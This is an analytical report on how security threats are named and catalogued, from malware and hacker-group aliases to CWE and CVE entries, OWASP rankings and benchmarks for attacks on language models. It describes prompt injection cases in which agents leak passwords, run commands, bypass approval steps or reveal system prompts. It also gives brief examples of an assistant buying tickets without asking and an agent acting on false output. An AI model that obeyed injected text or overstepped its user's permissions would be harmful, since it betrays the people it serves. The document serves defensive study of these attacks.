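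This became a practical problem in the spring of 2004, when at least three new versions of the Netsky worm appeared within a couple of days, along with new versions of other worms. Network administrators couldn't tell from the names whether their antivirus products covered the latest one. Kuo and Beck (2005), in *The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative*, described a remedy modelled on CVE. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, sponsored it and MITRE ran it. Antivirus companies would keep their own names and add a CME number, which they assigned as follows:

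1. A participating company sent in a sample of a high-profile threat.
2. An automated system gave the threat a random number between 1 and 999 and passed the sample to the other participants. The numbers were random so that nobody could guess the next one and assign it themselves.
3. For the next two hours, the system issued no more numbers automatically, in case a second company was reporting the same outbreak. The participants could still request another number if they agreed that a sample was new.
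4. The companies added the number to their products, websites and press statements.

One number covered a whole outbreak. The Nimda worm, for example, spread through emails, web pages and direct attacks on servers, all of which would have shared a number.

Companies could choose whether to put CME numbers in their products' malware names, and few seem to have done so. MITRE's *News & Events (2006 Archive)* (2006) lists 15 companies' names for CME-416. Ten used "Stration", two used a shortened form of it, two used "Warezov" and one used "Spamta". Only Microsoft's name included the number. For CME-711, which MITRE (2007) announced the following January, three of 17 names included it.

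CIO Insight's *US-CERT Malware Naming Plan Faces Obstacles* (2005) reported doubts that the program could keep up with fast outbreaks. According to eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005), analysts at a conference in Dublin questioned the program's value and its dependence on the big antivirus companies. By May 2008, when the columnist Larry Seltzer published *CME RIP*, the project was in a "decrepit state".

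MITRE's *CME Web Site Moved to Archive Status* gives a different reason for the closure. Starting in late 2006, attackers shifted from widespread worms to targeted malware, so the public had less need for common names. That is plausible, but CME numbers were already less useful than CVE numbers. A security team needs a CVE number to match one company's scan result to another company's patch. An antivirus product can detect and remove a worm under its own name, so its customers need a common number mainly when they read the news or compare products. MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME)* explains that MITRE moved the work to a project for describing what malware does.

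### How often antivirus products disagree

Some disagreements over malware labels are only about names. *MalDICT* (2023) gives the example of a file that different products label Andromeda, Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos, all names for one family. A list of aliases can reconcile these labels, but it can't correct another label that wrongly puts the file in the Zeus family.

*MOTIF* (2021) measured what remains after merging the aliases. Its researchers had scan reports for 3,095 malware files whose families they already knew, with each report combining the results of many antivirus products. They counted the products' labels as votes for a family:

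| Result of the vote | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct family | 1,178 | 38% |
| Wrong family | 719 | 23% |
| No clear majority | 1,198 | 39% |

Researchers commonly discard files unless most products agree on the family, but even among the remaining files the majority was right only 62% of the time. In 577 reports, no product gave the correct family. Products often named a variant of the right family or a related one, so some of these errors concern the boundaries between families.

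*Beyond Labeling* (2019) also found a large gap between two ways of naming malware families. It labelled 1,196 files with pattern-matching rules, then with AVClass, which picks the most likely family from the antivirus labels. AVClass found 42 families and could not assign a family to 101 files. Only three family names appeared in both sets of labels, partly because some of AVClass's families were subdivisions of broader ones. Researchers still depend on such tools, and *AndroTruth* (2025) warns that when several antivirus products make the same mistake, the tools may repeat it.

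### Why companies see different hacker groups

Naming hacker groups is harder, because outsiders usually can't see who belongs to them. A security company links break-ins with similar traces, such as the malware, the victim and the internet addresses the attackers used, and eventually names the cluster. If one server controls malware in a bank and an embassy, a company that protects both may conclude that a single group is responsible. Another company may know that two groups share the server, and a third may have no record of either break-in.

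*Hesperus is Phosphorus* (Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador, 2025) explains why companies can't easily settle such differences. The activity is short-lived, so a company that wasn't monitoring the affected computers at the time can't check another's findings. The records are private and commercially valuable, and privacy or national security laws may forbid sharing them. Even a company with good records can group attacks incorrectly. Analysts once attributed all attacks with a program called Winnti to a "Winnti Group", but later found that several groups were using it.

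Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 group names from 15 public sources and connected any two that a source listed as aliases. This produced 977 clusters. About 62% of them contained a single name, and only 2% contained 15 or more. Clusters with more reports about them strongly tended to contain more names (a correlation of 0.92), as one would expect if each company that studies a group adds its own name. A group may therefore have only one name because it has attracted little attention.

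One false link between aliases can also merge two large clusters, because if A is an alias of B, and B of C, a computer will treat A and C as the same group. For example, two different hacking campaigns were both called Operation Daybreak. One encyclopedia of hacker groups included a warning not to confuse them, but a list of aliases drawn from it still connected both groups to the name.

The largest cluster had more than 500 names, and a single link joined 114 of them, including the North Korean group Lazarus, to 400 others. The link came from one company's statement that "Dark Seoul" was another name for "Bronze Edison". Removing that link would eliminate about 35% of the alias pairs in the cluster. Roa and colleagues note that outsiders generally can't tell from public information whether such a statement is true.

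### The Microsoft and CrowdStrike table

In June 2025, CrowdStrike and Microsoft announced a joint table of their names for hacker groups (CrowdStrike, 2025). Analysts from the two companies compared their findings directly, whereas most earlier tables relied on outsiders comparing published reports. They had matched more than 80 groups by the time of the announcement. The table shows, for example, that Microsoft's "Midnight Blizzard" is CrowdStrike's "Cozy Bear". Microsoft also publishes its list of names in a form that security software can search.

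The companies chose a table because a common name would first require them to agree on which break-ins belong together. CrowdStrike says a universal standard is "not practical and may not be possible", since companies see different evidence and analyse it differently. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* also says the project is not about creating a single standard. With a table, each company can keep its brand and its own groupings, and change those groupings as it learns more.

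Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* rejects this reasoning and blames a lack of will. It argues that names such as "Wicked Panda" serve marketing, and that NATO and medicine have standardized names for aircraft and diseases. The marketing motive is real, but the comparison with aircraft is weak because two air forces can look at the same plane. More usefully, the article proposes that governments, which have intelligence that companies lack, quickly publish confirmed findings under plain names. That would at least address the shortage of shared evidence.

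The table doesn't always match a name to a single Microsoft group. In Microsoft's April 2026 version, CrowdStrike's "Labyrinth Chollima" appears beside four Microsoft groups, and "Imperial Kitten" beside three. Someone who reads about Labyrinth Chollima in a CrowdStrike report therefore can't tell which Microsoft group to look up. Mann and Christey wanted such mappings to show whether two entries are equal or only overlap, but Microsoft lists every match under "Other names" without making that distinction.

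Google and Palo Alto Networks were also due to contribute to the project. But in July 2026 Google introduced its own new names, which CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* described as "yet another naming system". Midnight Blizzard, which Google's security firm Mandiant had called APT29, became "Ice Relic". The change reduced duplication inside Google, where Mandiant and another team had kept separate names. In *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), Google also promises to preserve other companies' aliases in its platform, but warns that exact matches between companies are rarely possible.

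CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google now all give hacker groups two-word names in which one word indicates a country or motive. CrowdStrike uses "Bear" for Russia, Microsoft uses "Blizzard" and Google uses "Relic". The format has converged, but readers still have to learn each company's words.

### Do catchy names get bugs fixed?

In April 2014, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites use for encryption. They called it Heartbleed and gave it a logo and a website. Researchers gave later bugs names such as Shellshock, Poodle, Meltdown and Spectre. In 2016, researchers promoted a bug called Badlock with a full marketing campaign, but Red Hat, a software company, said it proved much less serious than they had suggested.

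The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University worried that dramatic names were drawing attention to the wrong bugs. In 2020 it started Vulnonym, a Twitter bot that gave each new CVE number a neutral name. The bot combined an adjective and a noun from a selected word list, regardless of the bug's severity. Ctrl.blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* criticized the results, and one headline mocked the name "Suggestive Bunny".

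CERT/CC did not expect researchers to stop choosing their own names. It said its Vulnonym experiment "really only tests whether names are more memorable than numbers", as quoted in Vumetric's *CERT/CC* (2020). Vulnonym couldn't have shown whether branding speeds up repairs, because every new CVE number was supposed to get a name, which left no unnamed group for comparison, and because a bot's tweet is very different from a logo and a press campaign.

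The security company Secunia thought that catchy names led to more patching. CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities* reports that more than 100 suppliers fixed 600 products within 40 days of the Heartbleed news. When OpenSSL released a set of fixes without a famous name that August, only 20 suppliers responded at first, with fixes for 50 products. The total had reached 75 after 100 days, but Secunia thought it should have been about 200 by then.

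Both cases involved OpenSSL, which makes the comparison fairer, but Secunia did not adjust for severity, and Heartbleed was serious enough to give suppliers good reason to hurry even without the name. The figures are also counts of products rather than rates. Secunia's estimate implies that suppliers had fixed about 38% of the products affected in August, but the report gives no comparable percentage for Heartbleed.

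IBM made another uncontrolled comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. Its Security Intelligence site reported that administrators had patched just over half of the servers affected by Heartbleed after two months. For an unbranded flaw in Apache Cordova, a tool for building mobile apps, 41% of affected banking apps had a fix after three months. IBM considered the rates only slightly different, though Heartbleed's was higher after less time. The comparison also mixes servers with phone apps, which different people have to update.

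Later evidence is no clearer. A security tester quoted in Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019) reported rarely finding Heartbleed but still finding old flaws known only by numbers. But Red Hat cites a 2017 scan that found more than 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed. Neither source compares flaws of equal severity.

Names plausibly help the press and the public talk about a bug, but without a fair test, their effect on patching is unknown. Such a test would match branded and unbranded bugs by severity, number of affected products and difficulty of repair, then compare how many news stories each received and how quickly people installed the fixes.

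### How attacks on language models compare

Names for AI attacks can advertise a company's research, as names for bugs and hacker groups do. But names can also multiply without that incentive. Companies kept their own versions of malware names, even though a label such as "W32/Stration.DS@mm" has little promotional value.

Malware is the closest parallel to AI attacks in how quickly new variants appear. Malware writers can release several versions in a week, and an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds. To cope, CME numbered only major outbreaks and put all the parts of each under one number. A shared list of AI attacks would also have to number techniques and ignore most changes of wording, as MITRE's ATLAS does.

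Researchers have more equal access to evidence about AI attacks than about hacker groups. When Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, other researchers could build a similar tool and try it. But an AI product's supplier may change the model before outsiders can repeat a published attack, and normally only the supplier can see how often real attackers use a technique against the product. Companies may therefore disagree about which attacks are common because they see different evidence, as they do with hacker groups.

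The comparison with hacker group names fails when the disagreement is about definitions. Better evidence could settle whether Cozy Bear and Midnight Blizzard are the same people, but whether a jailbreak is a type of prompt injection depends on how the terms are defined. OWASP and NIST could agree on a definition without exchanging any secret records, so they have less excuse than Microsoft and CrowdStrike for keeping different boundaries.

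Branded bugs also have CVE numbers, so anyone unsure what "Heartbleed" means can look up CVE-2014-0160. AI attack techniques have no such shared identifier.

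## How vulnerability databases record AI flaws

CWE can at least provide shared identifiers for the weaknesses that attacks on AI exploit. In April 2026, MITRE added a view for AI products to the catalogue. The view contained 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses at the time, and only four of those 17 were specific to AI.

CWE has few entries for AI flaws partly because each entry has to describe a cause. Researchers can name an attack on a model as soon as it works, even if they don't know why it works.

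### The four AI weaknesses

The table describes the four weaknesses, with an illustrative example of each.

| Entry | What the product gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | It recognizes images, sounds or other complex data automatically, but doesn't detect or handle inputs altered to fool it | Stickers on a road sign make a car's camera misread it |
| CWE-1426 | It doesn't adequately check a generative model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | A support chatbot passes on another customer's address |
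| CWE-1427 | It builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell that data from the developer's directives | An email gives orders to the assistant summarizing it |
| CWE-1434 | It runs a generative model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | A tool for medical records chooses its words too randomly |

CWE-1434 describes a mistake that doesn't need an attacker. MITRE added it in September 2025 (CWE Program, 2025), although there were then "no clear observed examples in CVE", according to the entry's text in CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail*. CWE can therefore list a mistake before anyone has recorded a resulting vulnerability. MITRE has also treated some AI entries as provisional. The 2024 version of its *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* discouraged using CWE-1426 to label real vulnerabilities.

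The other 13 weaknesses in the view also occur in products without AI. One is missing authorization, where a product doesn't check whether somebody is allowed to do what they ask. Another is deserialization of untrusted data, where a program loads a saved object without checking it properly. Developers often share models as saved files, so loading a model from a stranger can run code that the stranger put in the file.

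CWE 5.0, released in October 2026, added 16 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE filed none of them under the AI-specific heading, which kept the same four members. But it changed the links of the heading for general weaknesses in AI products, so some of the 16 may be relevant to AI without being specific to it. MITRE's announcement singled out CWE-1461, which concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation. The three new views in MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* cover coding guides for Python, Go and industrial controllers.

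### Phases for training and prompting

The bigger change for AI in version 5.0 was to let editors add AI-specific phases to record when a weakness arises. CWE entries link weaknesses, tests and remedies to phases of a product's life, such as design, implementation and configuration. The existing phases suit conventional software, but a model also learns much of its behaviour from data.

Two of the new phases appear in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of CWE-1427 kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. "Training" applies when a model's developer doesn't prepare it for malicious inputs. "Prompting" applies when people test the system with known injection techniques.

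MITRE had previously filed the training problem under "implementation", the same phase as advice on checking users' input. Often one company trains the model and another builds an application around it, and the new phases make it easier to see which company could act on each problem. However, both problems still have the same CWE number, so counting vulnerabilities by number can't separate them.

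### From a submission to CWE-1427

The term "prompt injection" appeared in a headline four days after Willison proposed it, but took more than two years to be added to MITRE's CWE list. The contributor Manjesh24 submitted an entry on 27 March 2023, and another, JosephTLucas, submitted one that August. Max Rattray of Praetorian submitted a third on 21 June 2024. MITRE used parts of the first two submissions in the final entry.

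CWE's AI Working Group discussed CWE-1427 at several meetings. According to MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs*, people from the CWE and CVE communities set up the group to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. MITRE published the entry on 19 November 2024, nearly 20 months after the first submission. It was the only new weakness in version 4.16, as MITRE's *Differences between Version 4.15 and Version 4.16* shows.

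To record prompt injection, MITRE's editors had to turn the name of an attack into a description of a mistake. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* locates the mistake in how a product constructs its prompts. It keeps "prompt injection" as an alternate term, but notes that the term is "attack-oriented" and covers the modification of prompts "whether due to this weakness or other weaknesses". The attack and the weakness are therefore not equivalent, because a prompt injection may succeed for another reason.

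MITRE placed CWE-1427 under CWE-77, command injection, in which a product builds a command from outside input without neutralizing the parts that could change what the command does. In CWE-1427, the prompt is the command and the language model carries it out. This classification is close to Willison's original comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection.

### Does "improper neutralization" fit?

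Neutralizing input means making its dangerous parts harmless, for example by rejecting them or marking them as plain data. The full title of CWE-77 refers to "special elements", such as punctuation that ends one command and starts another. MITRE left those words out of CWE-1427's title, which makes sense because an instruction to a language model can be an ordinary sentence with no special characters.

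The title fits products with narrow inputs, such as MITRE's tool that needs only two entry numbers, because the developer can reject everything else. It fits an email assistant much less well, because "improper" suggests that a proper neutralization was available, and nobody knows how to neutralize every instruction that ordinary sentences might contain.

MITRE acknowledges that there is "often no way" for a model to tell which instructions are malicious, but its recommended remedies don't fully reflect this. The January 2026 version rated removing misleading or dangerous characters as highly effective, and rated prompts that clearly separate the user's input from the developer's instructions as only moderately effective. The high rating is hard to justify for a sentence such as "forward the sales figures", which contains no unusual characters.

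In one of MITRE's examples, a joke-telling assistant has a secret token in its system prompt, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE first suggests telling the assistant to refuse such requests, then suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether. The second remedy is better because it doesn't depend on neutralizing malicious instructions. It limits the damage even if the model follows all of them, since the model no longer has the secret.

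A title about failing to separate instructions from data would describe the problem better, and the entry's definition already comes close to that. The present title's one practical advantage is that it shows developers who know other types of injection where to start.

### Excessive Agency as an old weakness

MITRE added "Excessive Agency", OWASP's name for giving a model too many permissions or too much freedom to act, to an existing entry instead of creating a new one. It is listed as another term for CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which covers any product that performs an operation with more power than it needs. A clear example is an assistant that only has to read a mailbox but logs in with an account that can also delete messages.

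The alias "Excessive Agency" lets developers who know OWASP's term find established advice about limiting permissions. It also avoids giving the same mistake a second number. Even a new name that OWASP ranks third among its risks can refer to a known cause.

But CWE-250 covers only part of what OWASP means. Suppose a travel assistant needs permission to buy tickets and buys an expensive one without asking. It had too much freedom, even though it had no unnecessary privilege. The alias also hides AI cases in vulnerability counts, because CWE-250 covers any ordinary program that runs with administrator rights for no good reason.

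### Is the cause new?

CWE's editors find it hard to decide which AI attacks need a new entry. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* says it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath. It notes that recent research has mostly studied the attacks, or how AI systems are designed and built. Research that starts from weaknesses is at an early stage, so the editors have little of it to draw on.

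They also believe that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses common to most kinds of software. Some evidence from security companies supports this. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* places the CVE-relevant exposure of Anthropic's Claude entirely in tools such as Claude Code, rather than in the underlying model. But the CVE system catalogs flaws in particular products, so it might not record a general tendency of models to obey injected text, however serious. Securin's *The Root Cause of AI Weaknesses* divides AI flaws into inherited and "AI-native" ones, which suggests that ordinary weaknesses don't explain all of them.

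Chang and colleagues at Cisco take the opposing view, that AI flaws have a cause specific to models. They argue that the control plane, which carries instructions, and the data plane, which carries content, are "generally not distinct" in AI systems, unlike in traditional software, and that this makes weaknesses harder to identify and manage. Database software gives programmers a safe way to separate instructions from content, but language models offer nothing as reliable.

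A flaw that Amazon disclosed in November 2026 supports this view. According to CIRCL's record, crafted content could make an agent in Kiro Web, Amazon's online coding product, run an attacker's commands. The flaw arose when the agent used specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. If the danger depends on the choice of model, the model's behaviour must be part of the cause.

MITRE's editors say the distinction between control and data "is not necessarily as deep" as AI specialists think. CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, describes insecure behaviour whether it comes from design, code, configuration or the data a model learned from. This suits a catalogue because editors can describe a weakness before anyone fully understands its origin. It helps less with fixing the weakness, because a programmer can't correct a learned tendency the way they would correct a line of code.

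The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most reported flaws in AI products could be ordinary while a smaller group results from models' failure to separate instructions from data. MITRE apparently accepts part of the second claim, since it gave that failure its own definition and number.

### Which AI flaws can get a CVE number

In February 2025, the CVE Program published *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, guidance that MITRE cites in its AI view. The program's general rules already covered flaws in AI products if someone could exploit them to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

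An AI flaw can get a number even if it does little harm or customers have nothing to install to fix it. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck assigned a number to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product whose chat assistant would reveal its hidden system prompt, and rated the severity as medium. A flaw in Kiro Web also got a number, although Amazon fixed it itself and told customers they didn't need to act.

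By the same rules, much of what people discuss in AI security falls outside CVE, including attack techniques, general weaknesses shared by many models, and harmful mistakes that no attacker could exploit.

Jailbreaks are harder to place, because a user who makes a chatbot write forbidden text hasn't necessarily seen private data, changed anything or stopped a service. On a plain reading of the rules, a supplier could reasonably refuse to give such a case a CVE number. If the same jailbreak exposed another customer's files, the argument for numbering it would be much stronger. This limits what CVE can record about AI, because about three-quarters of the distinct attacks in research papers from early 2026 aimed only to bypass safety rules.

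### The records labelled CWE-1427

GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 in early December. Both databases draw on the official CVE list but may count records differently, so the increase is approximate. One early record, for a GitLab flaw that exposed private issues, dates from February 2025, three months after MITRE published CWE-1427.

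These numbers are small for vulnerability databases. VulnCheck alone published more than 10,000 CVE records in the 180 days before CIRCL's count. The table shows six of the CWE-1427 records, taken from CIRCL and GCVE.

| Product and record | Published | What an attacker could do | CWE labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context7, CVE-2026-75130 | August 2026 | Plant instructions that make coding agents leak passwords and delete files | 1427 |
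| Strands Agents Tools, CVE-2026-78379 | August 2026 | Get around a human approval step and run code | 1427 |
| MoviePilot, CVE-2026-77931 | October 2026 | Hide instructions in web pages or download data and run system commands | 1427 |
| REMS, CVE-2026-126767 | November 2026 | Make a chat assistant reveal its system prompt | 1427 |
| Kiro Web, CVE-2026-136267 | November 2026 | Run commands in a user's online coding environment | 78 and 1427 |
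| IBM i, CVE-2026-124158 | December 2026 | Gain administrator rights through an unsafe call to a software library | 1427 |

The IBM record is almost certainly a mistake, because it describes a flaw in an operating system and doesn't mention a language model. IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for their components in places an attacker can control. Without this record, the total is 31.

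The MoviePilot flaw is an indirect prompt injection. MITRE warns that such cases may have a different root cause if a product builds prompts from outside sources it should not have trusted, and it says the same of jailbreaks. But MITRE doesn't name another weakness to use, and its longer description of CWE-1427 includes untrusted material from outside sources, so VulnCheck had good reason to choose that entry.

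MoviePilot also had an ordinary flaw. Its model could use a tool that ran system commands with few restrictions, and an attacker could bypass the safety check by having the model confirm the dangerous command. VulnCheck recorded only the prompting weakness. Amazon gave Kiro Web two numbers, one for prompting and one for operating system commands. The two products allowed similar attacks, but only Kiro Web would appear in a count of command injection flaws.

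MITRE's examples show how to record both parts. In one, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a program run code that was supposed to draw a chart. MITRE describes this as a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-94, code injection. A developer could break the chain at either point, and restricting what code can run is usually easier than making a model ignore every malicious instruction.

The total of 32 also leaves out some prompt injections. EchoLeak, for example, became public seven months after MITRE published CWE-1427, yet the databases still list it under broader injection weaknesses. Companies as different as GitLab, Amazon and VulnCheck have adopted the shared identifier, but the records under it are incomplete, and some are incorrect.

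### Thousands of attacks and four weaknesses

Iyer and colleagues found 2,521 groups of named attacks in research papers, while CWE has four weaknesses specific to AI. The ratio of about 630 groups per weakness means very little.

The counts of attack techniques and weaknesses rise for different reasons. If a researcher disguises an instruction in a new code, that may add one attack technique, but it adds no new weakness if the trick works for a reason already recorded, such as an application mixing outside text with its instructions. Similarly, attackers can write any number of malicious scripts for web pages, but CWE-79 covers all the products that fail to neutralize them.

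The lists also differ in scope. CWE-1434 concerns badly chosen settings, which can cause harm without any attack. Many attacks on AI products exploit one of the 13 general weaknesses listed in MITRE's view, so the four AI-specific entries were never meant to cover every named attack.

CWE's short list of AI weaknesses doesn't prove that most attack names are redundant, because two techniques with the same cause may need different filters or tests. The list may also be short because researchers know too little about causes. More than half of Iyer and colleagues' groups are jailbreaks, but CWE has no AI entry devoted to jailbreaks. CWE-1426 could cover a product that fails to check for forbidden output, but it doesn't describe why the model's safety training failed. If researchers understood that cause well enough for MITRE to define it as a weakness, one new entry could cover more than a thousand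 existing attack names.

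## What categories do to defenders' priorities

A security team can describe a flaw accurately with CWE and still not know whether to fix it before others. OWASP's Top 10 is meant to help with that choice. The most direct test would be to give the list to some teams but not to comparable ones, and see which prevented more harm. Such studies are hard to find for AI security. The available evidence is indirect, and concerns how experts rank risks, which attacks researchers test and how well severity scores distinguish between attacks.

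### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP based earlier editions of its list on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, it also checked their vote against records of vulnerabilities and harm. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Its classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, and it set aside the other 14% or so because they lacked detail. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to influence the ranking.

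OWASP calls all these records incidents, but vulnerability databases also list flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak. Some of the records therefore show only what could have caused harm. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, went too far in telling ReversingLabs that the incident data shows what has caused real-world harm.

The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. An example with three imaginary risks shows how such weights work. Each risk has a score from 0 to 100 for votes and another for incidents, and its combined score is 0.75 × votes + 0.25 × incidents. The last column shows the combined score if both counted equally.

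| Imaginary risk | Votes | Incidents | Score at 75/25 | Score at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 76.25 | 57.5 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 52.5 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 50 | 40 |

B finishes ahead of C because its 70-point lead in incidents is worth 17.5 points in the final score, while C's 20-point lead in votes is worth 15. B would overtake A only if incidents counted for more than 44% of the score.

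On OWASP's real list, Misinformation resembles B. Invicti reports that it ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It rose two places, to seventh. Prompt Injection resembles A because it came first but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

The project's leaders gave incidents the smaller weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners. Their caution was reasonable, because Lambros and Wilson's check showed that the models' labels were often wrong. But a small weight limits the effect of those errors without correcting them.

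The ranks are also relative, so an entry can fall even if its risk has not. Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth to tenth even as OWASP widened the entry's scope. Patel explained that it fell "because everything above it got more urgent, not because output handling got safe". The new rank is therefore not a good reason for a team to stop checking its models' outputs.

### Why prompt injection ranks first with few incidents

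OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". In its report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP writes that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

There is good evidence that attackers are attempting injections. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Defences stop many attempts, and in two public competitions only about 2% of the distinct attack texts achieved their goal. But that rate would not deter someone who can send email cheaply. If each of 50 emails had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time.

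But the defence effect is hard to test with a count of successful attacks, because it would be low whether defenders were stopping most attacks or the attacks were rarely dangerous. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident record. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are improving at detecting them. His claim fits OWASP's explanation only if other defences, such as limits on what a model can do after a successful injection, are preventing most of the harm.

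Another explanation is that databases file injections under their consequences. Damianakis and Psounis describe a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which an instruction in a source-code comment could let an attacker run programs on a user's computer. Someone could reasonably file the flaw under either the injected instruction or the running of programs. OWASP's list makes the second choice more likely because it includes both methods of attack and their results.

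*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (Citadelo, 2026) describes an assistant that only needs to read and summarize email but can also send it. An attacker could use an injection to make it email a confidential document to a stranger. This attack could count as Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency or Sensitive Information Disclosure. The models that sorted OWASP's records were usually right when they labeled a record Prompt Injection, but that doesn't show how many injections they put under other headings.

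Practitioners may also overrate prompt injection because its name is well known. Many voters already knew it as the top risk because it has come first in every edition of OWASP's list. Several of OWASP's sponsors sell AI security products, although there is no evidence that they influenced the vote. Prompt injection could also deserve its reputation, as EchoLeak's high severity score suggests.

The three explanations have different consequences for a team's budget, so it would be useful to know how much each contributes.

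| Explanation | Data that would support it | What a team should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Defences prevent most incidents | Companies block many attempts, and similar products with weaker defences suffer many more successful injections | Keep paying for the defences |
| Databases record the consequence | Many cases under other headings turn out to have started with an injection | Record the route and the result separately |
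| Voters overrate a famous name | Experts rank the risk lower when they see a description without the name, and losses are small even in poorly defended products | Spend more on other risks |

Microsoft classified EchoLeak as information disclosure, which shows that some attacks are filed by their consequences. This practice probably explains part of the gap. Anyone with OWASP's records could estimate how much by labelling a sample twice, once for how the attack began and once for the harm. Testing the defence effect would be harder because it requires companies' private logs of blocked attempts. A European reporting duty that began on 11 September 2026 is not aimed at blocked attempts, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026).

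The high count for Misinformation needs similar care. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* concludes that the most expensive failures are those with no attacker. But the ranking used the number of records, not their cost, and the two could differ greatly. Misinformation may also be easier to report, because a user can often see that a chatbot's answer is wrong, whereas the victim of an indirect injection may never notice it.

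Even so, the incident data drew attention to a risk that voters had placed near the bottom. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. The harm can be greater if an agent itself acts on the false answer.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers and developers often compare models and defences with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests. A company that chooses a defence by its benchmark score therefore relies on the benchmark's choice of attacks. To examine that choice, Iyer and colleagues arranged their 24 combinations of target and defence in a grid, with a row for each of the four targets.

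Iyer and colleagues placed three main benchmarks on this 24-cell grid. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods to test whether a model will produce harmful content, and covers four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent, with 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo, with 629, both test whether an indirect injection can make an agent misuse its tools or leak information, and they cover the same two cells. Together the three benchmarks cover at most six cells, and three other public benchmarks they checked covered no additional ones.

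The 25% figure depends heavily on how one counts. The six cells contain 409 of the 507 attack categories in Iyer and colleagues' tree, or about 81%, because benchmark designers and researchers have concentrated on the same types of attack. But 81% overstates coverage, since a benchmark can cover a cell while testing only a few of the attacks in it. HarmBench's 18 methods, for example, cover cells with 364 categories. The tree also has no category in the cell for stealing information by indirect injection, even though EchoLeak did that and two of the benchmarks test for it.

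The clearest finding is that none of the six benchmarks tests for service disruption, where an attacker makes a product slow, expensive or unavailable. Published attacks can make a model generate 46 times as many tokens or respond 100 times more slowly, and OWASP ranks Unbounded Consumption sixth. A company comparing models with these benchmarks would not learn which was most exposed to such attacks. Other tests may exist, since Iyer and colleagues cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper on measuring excessive output.

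This is one of the better arguments for categories, because a list of benchmark scores would not have revealed the gap. Iyer and colleagues use the empty row to describe what a new benchmark should measure, including the tokens, time and cost of each request. The benchmark should also state how many requests the attacker can send, since thousands of expensive requests are a much bigger problem than one.

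But an empty cell isn't necessarily a priority. None of the benchmarks tests attacks on a model's internal workings, and some of these attacks require access that users of an online chatbot don't have. Iyer and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 271 practitioners which found that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. A benchmark designer could therefore fill many cells without helping most companies.

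Damianakis and Psounis studied a different gap, in how well benchmarks cover the ways attackers write their texts. They labelled each benchmark's attack templates with the six classes of PIAtlas and counted a class as present if at least 5% of the templates used it. InjecAgent and ASB, another agent benchmark, use two of the six classes. AgentDojo and the similar AgentDyn use four. None of the four benchmarks contains scenario framing.

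They compared the benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. Its defences included filters for malicious prompts, and participants could adjust their attacks after seeing them fail. For each class, the table gives the share of attack templates that used it, followed by the number of publicly disclosed incidents in which it appeared.

| Class | Benchmarks | Competition | Incidents, out of 13 |
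|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 13 |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 1 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 2 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | 2 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | 2 |

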